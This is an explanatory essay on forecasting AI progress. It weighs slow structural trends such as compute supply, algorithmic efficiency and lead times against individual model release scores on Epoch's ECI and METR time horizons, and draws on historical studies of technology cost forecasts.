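# How to weigh slow structural trends against individual model releases when forecasting AI progress

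## The forecasting question and the two kinds of evidence

Forecasting AI progress means estimating how capable AI systems will be at some future date, or when they will reach a given level of capability. Forecasters have two kinds of evidence. The first is quantities that change slowly: the supply of chips and power, the stock of training data, the pace at which institutions adopt or regulate AI, and the average rate at which test scores have risen over the years. The second is the scores that companies publish with new models. A new model comes out every few weeks, and the forecaster has to decide whether its scores are a reason to change the forecast.

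It helps to forecast something definite, such as the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in one year and in five years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, produces the ECI by combining each model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number. Traders on the prediction-market site Manifold have already bet on a short-range version, *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, which is settled by the top score that Epoch reports at the end of December. In April 2026 they gave a 28% chance to a score between 170 and 175, 26% to 175–180 and 8% to 185 or higher. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, scored 174. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

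### How ECI turns test results into one number

No single benchmark could carry a five-year question. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, Epoch AI notes, which means that the leading models all score near 100% and the test no longer separates them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues that introduced the method, gets round this by linking benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. The statistics come from item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare pupils who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets it out, each model has a capability C (its ECI), and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

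expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises with capability around that point. Epoch's example compares two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4: ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08. A model whose capability rises from 140 to 150 goes from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. The fit uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or computing power, so if the best capability scores rise in a straight line over time, that trend comes from the data rather than from an assumption in the fit.

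The formula also explains why equal point gains represent equal steps. Rearranging it shows that the logarithm of the odds of success equals α(C − D), so ten more points multiply the odds by the same factor wherever the model started. That factor is about eight on ARC-AGI and a little over two on WeirdML. Raw percentages don't work this way, since going from 89% to 99% takes far more capability than going from 50% to 60%. ECI is already logarithmic, so a forecaster can plot it on a linear axis. Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it cautions that only the differences between scores are meaningful, not their absolute values.

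In November 2026 Epoch changed how it estimates the ECI. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) introduced the new method, which gives each model a probability distribution over possible capabilities. Epoch now publishes the mean and a 90% credible interval for any model with at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%. ECI scores for models stronger than GPT-4 changed by only about one point on average. The benefit of the new method is that it can estimate how likely one model is to be more capable than another. For example, Bogaart and colleagues give Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Within two weeks, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) criticized the treatment of perfect scores. Epoch's statistical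 model cannot handle exactly 100%, so Epoch trims such scores to 99.9%. Because 99.9% and 99.99% are far apart on a logistic curve, the choice of ceiling can affect the capability estimates.

Anthropic keeps its own version of ECI, called AECI. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes on Anthropic's documentation, Anthropic adapted Epoch's code and fitted it to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so a model's AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable. A forecaster can compare slopes within either index but should not join the two series into one.

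### Time horizon and doubling time

The other measure that forecasters rely on is the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon, where the curve crosses 80%, is shorter. A two-hour horizon at 50% means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, not that the model can work for two hours.

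Horizons have grown exponentially, so forecasters describe the growth by its doubling time. With a starting horizon h and a doubling time T, the horizon after t months is h × 2^(t/T). If h is one hour, a doubling time of four months gives eight hours after one year and about 33,000 hours, or some sixteen working years, after five. A doubling time of five months gives about 4,100 hours after five years. A one-month difference in the doubling time therefore changes the five-year forecast by a factor of eight. The difference is easier to see on a logarithmic axis than on an ordinary one, because both paths become straight lines with slightly different slopes.

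Epoch AI estimated that five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when ECI launched. The best scores have recently risen by 14 points a year, which at that rate would mean a doubling about every four months. The conversion may have drifted since launch.

### Inputs, trends and releases

Structural inputs, the long-run trend, the recent trend and individual model releases behave quite differently, but people discussing AI progress often treat them as the same thing.

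Structural inputs are the slow quantities that drive or limit progress. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023, and a November entry in Epoch AI's *Publications* puts the growth of Anthropic's spending on compute at fourfold a year. Such figures are available quarterly at best and are subject to error. Some of the evidence on capacity suggests a further slowdown, but the effect is not statistically significant. To forecast ECI from an input, the forecaster must also supply a link from compute to capability. But inputs give early warning, because companies must order chips and build data centres long before they can train on them.

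The long-run trend is the average rate of improvement over all the years with data. The table that Epoch AI published with its analysis of the record scores lists GPT-4 at 126.2 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 in June 2026, an average gain of about 11 points a year. One more model would hardly change the average of a long series, but ECI's covers less than four years, which is short for a "long-run" trend, and ending it at Fable 5.2 instead raises the average to about 13.

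The recent trend is the rate over the last year or two. Epoch AI finds that since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem step by step before answering), the best score has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 for models without that training. A recent trend shows a change of pace sooner than a long average does, but it rests on fewer observations and depends on the chosen starting date. Whether the pace has risen again since late 2025 is a separate and harder question. METR concluded that it has, in a report on Anthropic that Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

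Individual model releases are the evidence that changes most often and gets by far the most attention. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* describes accounts that pass on leaks and rumours about the next model, with tens of thousands of followers and, in one case, more than 130,000. It also describes posters who resort to numerology to guess a launch date. A single release is a rough measurement. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 ran from 159.3 to 165.8, a width of more than five months of progress at the recent rate. Some intervals are much wider, such as the one for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which ran from 140.5 to 157.8.

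Scores also move after publication, because Epoch fits all the models jointly and each new result can shift the old scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra 166, and by November its score was 169. Which model was ahead also depended on the skill the forecaster cared about. In Lee's breakdown, Astra led the mathematics benchmarks with 170 but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167.

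### The residual

The information a release can add to a forecast is its residual, the gap between its score and the score the trend predicted for its date. Three releases show that the residual has little to do with whether a release sets a record. The predictions below come from straight lines fitted to the record-setting reasoning models in Epoch's table. For the first two rows, each line uses only the records before that release. For Fable 5.2, the line stops at Claude Fable 5, so it leaves out Astra.

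| Release | Date | Score | Trend prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.6 | −2.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 161.8 | +0.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 | +6.1 |

All three models set records. Claude Fable 5 was the best model on this index, but it gave almost no reason to revise a forecast. Someone who had extended the trend line in May already expected a score near 162 in June and had included it in their forecast for 2027. GPT-5 Pro's record was, if anything, mild evidence of a slowdown, since it beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, less than the trend implied.

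Fable 5.2, by contrast, scored six points above the trend line, or about five months of progress at the recent rate. The line is based on scores from before the November change of method, but the gap is too large for that change to explain. Bogaart and colleagues also place the model above the pre-Astra trend, though they add that its score "is just one data point". How far a gap of this size should move a forecast has to be calculated, and the result depends on how much such scores normally vary around the trend.

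How much the six points matter depends on the forecast's horizon. A forecaster can start from 174, treating all six points as real and lasting, or from the trend line's 168, treating them as noise. Over one year, that choice moves the forecast by 6 points, while the choice between a trend of 11 points a year and one of 14 moves it by only 3. Over five years, the starting point still moves it by 6 points, but the slope moves it by 15. News about one model can reasonably dominate an argument about next year's best score, but the best score in 2031 depends mostly on the slope, and so on whether the structural inputs can sustain it.

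### Three targets that need different evidence

A benchmark score is the easiest thing to forecast because the trend is measured in the same unit as the target. The date of a capability milestone is harder to forecast because the forecaster must also say what level of the measure corresponds to the milestone.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define an automated coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. They used to forecast its arrival from METR's time horizon but now see "huge weaknesses" in doing so, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They now prefer to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a threshold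 of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

The starting value is the weak point in this calculation. A survey of Anthropic employees gave an average uplift of 4, while Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. With the other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 4 today moves the date forward to autumn 2027, and 1.04 moves it back to 2030. The overall forecasts, which assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, differ accordingly, with median dates of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Lifland also leaves a 10% chance that the date falls after October 2070.

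Two further milestones come up often in AI forecasts. A superhuman AI researcher is a system that can do everything the best human AI researchers do, faster than they can, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. That includes choosing which experiments to run, so evidence about coding covers only part of it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, and surveys use different questions. AI Impacts, a research group that polls machine-learning researchers, asks when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question about a single system that must, among other things, pass a long adversarial Turing test and assemble a model car. Because definitions differ this much, two people who agree about every trend can still give dates for AGI that are decades apart.

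Benchmark scores are even less direct evidence of economic effects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give several reasons for this gap: designers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier models rather than people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models to the test. The authors gave models real work from their own institute, such as graphic design and research planning, and graded it by the standard they apply to staff. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the two that by then topped ECI, and none met the employee standard.

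In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a similar complaint about time horizons. Using data published by OpenAI and Google, he argues that the real internal tasks AI completes are far shorter than METR's chart implies. He also argues that the length of tasks completed at 80% success in OpenAI's data grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predict. If he is right, the chart may still be a sound basis for forecasting next year's benchmark scores, but forecasting output or employment would require trends in completed work and in adoption, and those series are shorter and patchier than ECI.

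## How well past trends have predicted technology

A five-year forecast of ECI depends mostly on the slope of the trend, so a forecaster needs to know whether slopes tend to last. AI measures can be tested over only a few years, which is too short a period to show this. Many other technologies have records of ten to forty years, mostly of costs. Researchers have used those records to measure how wrong a forecaster would have been by simply extending the trend.

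### Two laws that are hard to tell apart

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, among them transistors, aluminium, solar panels and beer. They compared six proposed laws of progress, and the two best known did well. Moore's law, in its general form, makes the cost of one unit fall exponentially with time:

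y = B · e^(−at)

Here y is the inflation-adjusted cost, t is the time in years, a is the rate of decline and B is a constant. Wright's law goes back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane costs. It makes cost depend on x, the total number of units produced so far:

y = B · x^(−w)

Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), whether the doubling takes one year or ten. The usual explanation is learning by doing, which means that an industry gets better at making something as it makes more of it.

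Nagy and colleagues tested the laws by hindcasting. They picked a past year, fitted each law to the data available by then, and compared its forecasts with what happened later. This is a harder test than fitting a curve to known data. William Nordhaus had proposed a law that combines time and cumulative production. It fitted the past well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

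Forecasts using Wright's law were the most accurate, with Moore's close behind. The differences between the laws were about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies, so accuracy depended much more on the technology than on the law. The 2.5% annual growth in error given in the abstract is the growth of the square root of the logarithmic error, which makes the forecasts seem more accurate than they were. In terms of cost, the typical forecast was off by about 10% after one year, a factor of 1.5 after ten years and a factor of about 3 after twenty.

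The two laws perform so similarly because production tends to grow exponentially too. If cumulative production is x = A · e^(gt), then t = ln(x/A)/g, and substituting this into Moore's law gives Wright's law with w = a/g. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues found that this relationship holds closely across their data. For solar panels, log cost fell by 0.121 a year on average while the log of cumulative production rose by 0.318. The ratio is 0.38, which matches the direct estimate of w and corresponds to a 23% cost reduction per doubling of cumulative production.

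Those solar figures come from Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, which ran hindcasts on 51 products. The hindcasts for Wright's law used actual future production figures, which no real forecaster has, yet they were only slightly better than those for Moore's law. Wright's law relies on cumulative production, a running total that smooths out yearly booms and slumps and so grows at a nearly steady rate.

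Wright's law and Moore's law make different predictions when the growth rate of production changes. If solar production began to grow faster, Wright's law would predict that costs would fall faster, while Moore's law would predict that they would keep falling at the same rate. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to say which is right, although they suspect that Moore's law does worse over long horizons. Lafond and colleagues cite two earlier tests that conflict. In one, Wright's law did far better. In the other, costs kept falling exponentially even where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

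The AI counterpart of Moore's law is a trend line through scores plotted against time, and the counterpart of Wright's law is a forecast from a structural input such as compute. Input-based forecasts are harder to make, and the cost data give little reason to prefer them while the input grows steadily. But the growth of AI computing capacity has slowed since 2023, and when growth changes like this, the two methods give different forecasts and there is the least historical evidence for choosing between them. Input-based forecasts also depend on more than the learning rate. In *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen, the cost projections changed materially with the assumptions about how learning spreads between regions and designs, even when the learning rate stayed the same.

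### A formula for the size of the error

A trend forecast is much more useful with an error range, and Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks in a random walk are permanent, so if the cost drops unexpectedly this year, next year's forecast starts from the new cost. If costs scattered around a fixed line, the forecast would still start from the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk predicted costs more accurately than the fixed line on average, especially at short horizons.

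A forecaster who starts from Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 rather than the trend line's 168 is assuming a random walk. The cost data support that choice only weakly, because a yearly industry-wide price probably contains less measurement error than one model's score.

For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m years of data, the expected squared error is

K² (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the drift perfectly. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows with every year of the forecast. When the forecast extends further ahead than the record goes back (τ > m), the second term is larger, so most of the uncertainty is about the drift.

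Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, making more than 6,000 forecasts up to twenty years ahead, each from only six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as the formula implies. Shocks were correlated, so a year of unusually fast progress tended to be followed by another. Adding a term that carries 63% of one year's shock into the next year's change brought the formula into line with the data. Because they chose the 63% to match the errors, the model is now tested by how well it fits across the twenty separate horizons, not by the overall size of the errors.

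They also found that forecasts improved as they lengthened the data window from 4 to 16 years. If rates of improvement had changed often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. For these technologies at least, the long-run trend was a better guide than the recent one. Technologies that improved faster were also more volatile, with K rising by about three-quarters of a point for each extra point of yearly improvement.

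Solar panels show how quickly the range widens. Farmer and Lafond had 33 years of price changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15, and a 2013 price of $0.82 per watt. Their formula, including the correction for correlated shocks, gives these forecasts in 2013 dollars:

| Year | Median price per watt | 95% range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55–1.01 | 1.8 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.19–1.28 | 6.6 |
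| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07–1.29 | 18 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02–1.18 | 62 |

Solar panel prices fell by about 10% a year for 33 years, yet the method still gives a 5% chance that panels will be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. Without the correction for correlated shocks, it would give only about a 1% chance.

### Trend lines against experts

The common alternative to extrapolating trends is to ask experts. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested both approaches on six energy technologies. It compared experts' past probability forecasts, and forecasts generated with Wright's and Moore's laws, against actual costs in 2019. Actual costs fell within the models' ranges more often than within the experts', and the models' median forecasts were closer. For 2030, experts mostly gave narrower ranges than the models,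 which is worrying because the experts' earlier ranges had missed more often.

Both approaches underestimated progress in almost all six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change across the energy sector, driven by policy, social pressure and markets. If so, the six technologies aren't six independent tests, because the same forces affected them all. The direction of the error also doesn't generalise, since Farmer and Lafond found some evidence that progress was slightly slower than the trend had predicted at horizons beyond eleven years.

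Experts have also been wrong in both directions. Farmer and Lafond note that for decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Many projections for solar panels and batteries are still too pessimistic, according to *Clean technology cost projections*. In Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*, the energy expert Gambhir offers a social explanation: people who predict an 80% price drop within ten years risk getting laughed at, even though solar prices have already fallen that fast. He adds that prices could still hit a floor.

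Experts may be more useful if forecasters ask them about a technology's characteristics instead of the final number. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much customisation they needed, then converted those ratings into learning rates using data from similar technologies. When they checked the method against the history of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83–100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs.

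*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) looked at nine attributes of past forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Mullins, one of the co-authors, had prepared a related study for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. In that study, quantitative trend methods were better than opinion at predicting when something would happen, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

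Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not tell why from their data. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports a similar result for a list Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967 of a hundred innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Judges rated fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communication. Forecasters may have done better on computing because it had unusually steady trends to extrapolate, though neither study shows this.

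### Jumps and trends that ended

Averages over many technologies can hide the cases in which a trend line failed completely. The research group AI Impacts looked for such cases in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020). It measures the size of a jump as the number of years of progress, at the old rate, that arrived early. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. If the record reaches 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years.

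The group investigated 38 trends and found at least one jump of more than ten years' progress in 20 of them, and at least one of more than a hundred years' progress in 15. Many of these trends were so short or uneven that a large departure from them meant little. Ten events each produced a clear jump of a century or more, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons.

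These numbers overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts (2019) followed no formal procedure for choosing cases and deliberately looked for discontinuous ones. Even in this selection, only 1.4% of new data points were clear jumps of a century or more. The two AI series, the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in the ImageNet image-recognition contest, showed no jump of more than ten years. However, AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, had only two earlier years to compare with.

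This is only limited reassurance for AI forecasters, because AI Impacts' list includes only jumps worth at least ten years of progress, which is a very long time in a fast-moving field. At the recent rate of 14 ECI points a year, a model would have to beat the trend by 140 points to count as even a moderate jump. Fable 5.2 beat it by six. A release that delivered two years of progress at once would upset most AI forecasts but would be too small for the list.

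Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains how several of the jumps came about. In the case of transatlantic flight, aeroplanes had gradually been getting faster for years, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When they could, in 1919, the record speed jumped about fourfold. An AI milestone that requires several skills could arrive in the same way, if models improve gradually at most of the skills for years before they gain the last one.

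How far ahead of its trend a technology appears also depends on the measure and curve chosen. The 1858 telegraph was a huge advance for short messages, but it was so slow that a ship would have carried a text of more than about 1,400 words faster. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that steepens towards a vertical limit. Grace found the earlier data fitted the second curve better.

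Some jumps were level shifts, after which progress continued at the old rate. Others came with a trend break, a lasting change in the rate. The Fairey Delta 2 aircraft put the airspeed record 19 years ahead of its trend in 1956, and the average gain then rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour a year. Forecasts that extended the old trend would have been far too low. Extending the new trend from 1976 would have added more than 6,000 miles per hour to the record by now, but the 1976 record still stands. The cost of building coal-fired power plants fell for much of the twentieth century, then began to rise around 1980.

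Farmer and Lafond argue that such breaks, several of which occur in their data, are not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. Their error ranges already include the effect of those breaks. This is a fair defence of the method for a typical technology, but it is weaker for a forecast of a single technology, which will either have no break or show the full effect of one.

### How far this applies to AI

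The cost studies probably overstate how reliable trend lines are. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had improved significantly, dropping nuclear power among others. They applied this filter to each technology's full record, so a technology whose progress stalled halfway was more likely to be dropped, though a forecaster at the halfway point could not have known to exclude it. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their data similarly come from published experience curves rather than a representative sample. Forecasts of AI may have the same bias, since people chose to forecast it after it had started improving quickly. AI Impacts' sample is biased in the opposite direction, towards jumps, so the reliability of an ordinary technology trend probably lies between the two sets of results.

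A capability score is also a less stable unit than a price. These formulas make sense for ECI because it is already logarithmic, like the costs in them, but the benchmarks that make up ECI change, whereas a kilowatt-hour is the same every year. Farmer and Lafond had a milder version of this problem with products such as television sets, which improved in quality while the data recorded only their price. They expect that more consistent units would have made their forecasts more accurate, so a changing unit should make AI forecasts less accurate.

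Scores on a single benchmark also level off as they approach the maximum, whereas a cost can keep halving. By Epoch AI's formula, a model with an Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) of 165 should score 98.4% on ARC-AGI and one with an ECI of 175 should score 99.8%, so progress would seem to have stopped on a chart of scores. A plateau near the top of a benchmark is therefore no evidence that the underlying trend has ended.

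The short record is the most serious limitation, and more frequent releases do little to fix it. In a random walk, the best estimate of the drift is the last value minus the first, divided by the years between them. The releases in between, even if there are fifty in a year, help average out measurement error and estimate the volatility but add almost nothing to the estimate of the drift.

The error formula gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty in an ECI forecast. Transistors were the steadiest of the computer hardware that Farmer and Lafond studied, with a yearly volatility of about half their drift. ECI has risen by about 13 points a year since GPT-4, so if it is equally steady, its yearly volatility, K, is a little over 6 points. With 3.7 years of data, the five-year forecast is then a gain of 65 points with a standard error of about 21, which gives a 95% range of about 22 to 108.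 Correlated shocks would widen the range further. If the record were ten times as long, the standard error would be about 15 points. ECI may prove steadier than transistors, but 3.7 years of data are too few to tell.

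## Projecting compute supply and what it implies for capability

Projecting compute is most useful if its growth is about to change, and there are good reasons to think it is. Forecasters start with the money companies spend on chips and data centres. They then estimate how many chips the money buys, when sites and power will be ready to run them, how much of the capacity AI companies use for training, and how much more those companies get from each unit of compute as their algorithms improve.

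### From spending to training runs

Most of the growth rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (both 2026). Companies publish their capital spending, and OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity. The other rows are estimates, and the last is one researcher's best guess.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | 1.7× | 2025–26 |
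| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | since 2023 |
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |
| OpenAI's power capacity | 3× | 2023–25 |
| OpenAI's computing power | 4× | 2023–25 |
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5× | since 2020 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 10× (80% interval 2–50×) | recent years |

Multiplying the first two rows gives 2.5, the same as the third. This match is a limited check, because Epoch's figures for performance and computing power both describe chip sales. It mainly confirms that spending on chips has grown about as fast as overall capital spending. Capital spending for 2026 totals nearly $700 billion, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), and some of that pays for leases and power contracts.

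A forecaster needs the stock of chips in use, but chip sales measure only the additions to it. Epoch AI measures both in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same peak computing power. By the end of 2025 companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times the total a year earlier, so roughly 13 million were sold in 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, companies will buy 33 million in 2026 and the stock will reach 53 million, a 2.7-fold increase. The stock's annual growth will then gradually fall towards 2.5-fold. In November 2026, Epoch's *AI scaling* reported that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, close to this projection.

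New chips also take time to start running after they are sold. About 16 million of the 20 million chips were running at the end of 2025 if the delay is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two.

Sites and power give the earliest warning of a slowdown. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at about $38 billion. Such a site takes about two years to build, so most of those opening in late 2028 must be under construction by the end of 2026, and forecasters can count them then. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest now is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by January 2028. If nothing larger opens first, the next doubling will take about eleven months.

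Power capacity also gives an estimate of a company's compute. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch converts these figures to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, using the specifications of the chips OpenAI probably had. Compute grew faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt.

OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world's chip supply has grown because they have held only a small share of it, probably 15–20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. They can't keep this up for long. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, they will have 40% after about two and a half years and over 80% after five. From then on, they can grow only about as fast as total supply. For total supply to quadruple every year, with chips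 improving at the current rate, annual spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold each year from a base near $1 trillion. Epoch considers that feasible only if AI speeds up economic growth dramatically.

A similar limit applies within each company. A training run uses only part of a company's compute, and most of the rest goes to experiments and to inference, which means running finished models for users. Suppose the final training run takes 10% of research compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year while research compute grows 2.5-fold along with the company's total, that share doubles every year and reaches 80% in three years. Training runs can therefore keep growing fivefold a year for only a short time after growth in chip supply slows.

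### Effective compute and algorithmic efficiency

Companies also learn to do more with the same compute. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a company can match last year's model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this efficiency gain, so when compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold.

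Estimates of the efficiency gain vary widely. A study that MIT CSAIL helped to publicise found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. It covered only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in models from 2012 to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covered 2023 to 2025, included later stages of training, and estimated a gain of 16- to 60-fold a year. Ho found published estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

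Much of this spread comes from limited data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks saturate too soon to link old models to new ones, so many estimates rest on a trend line fitted to a handful of models. Others rely on the assumption that all companies have equally good software at any given time. Ho reports a criticism that this assumption could have inflated one of his estimates up to ninefold. His best guess is 10-fold a year, but he allows for anything from 2-fold to 50-fold.

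Whether efficiency would keep improving if compute grew more slowly matters even more. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations one at a time from small models and measured the effect. Together with innovations described elsewhere, these explained less than a 100-fold gain. Much of the remainder came from methods that help more as models get bigger. In one comparison, the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. On this account, part of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from the growth of compute and would slow if that growth slowed.

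However, the largest of these experiments used about 10^18 operations, while the conclusions extend to 10^23. The study also did not account for improvements in training data, which Ho thinks have contributed a lot. He points out that models improved in the year before he wrote even though training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily than scale.

### The lead-time argument

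Money may also turn into compute more slowly as projects get bigger. Edelman and Ho (2025), in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, compared the time needed to add capacity at different levels of investment:

| Main constraint | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million–1 billion | 0.5 years |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
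| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

As investment grows ten-thousandfold, from $30 million to $300 billion, the lead time rises from almost nothing to four or five years, or roughly one extra year for every tenfold increase. Edelman and Ho argue that investors will fund one step and see what it earns before deciding on the next, rather than commit a trillion dollars at once. Longer lead times therefore lengthen every step.

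Their example is OpenAI, which in 2025 had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. Without longer lead times, the stock reaches $1 trillion after

ln(1,000/15) / ln(2.2) = 5.3 years,

or around the end of 2030. The increase amounts to 1.8 tenfold steps, so adding one year for each would only move the date to 2032 or 2033. Edelman and Ho get 2035 because the delays accumulate. They give no formula, but their date follows if each year's growth takes an extra amount of time equal to the lead time added so far. The first tenfold increase would normally take 2.9 years. During it the added lead time rises from zero to one year, averaging half a year, so it costs about 1.5 years. The rest would normally take 2.4 years, with an average added lead time of 1.4 years, and costs another 3.4. The total delay is 4.9 years, which puts the trillion-dollar stock in late 2035.

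The date depends heavily on how much extra lead time each tenfold increase adds. Edelman and Ho say "around a year" but later refer to 8 months and consider 4 months plausible. In the same calculation, 8 months gives 2034 and 4 months gives 2032.

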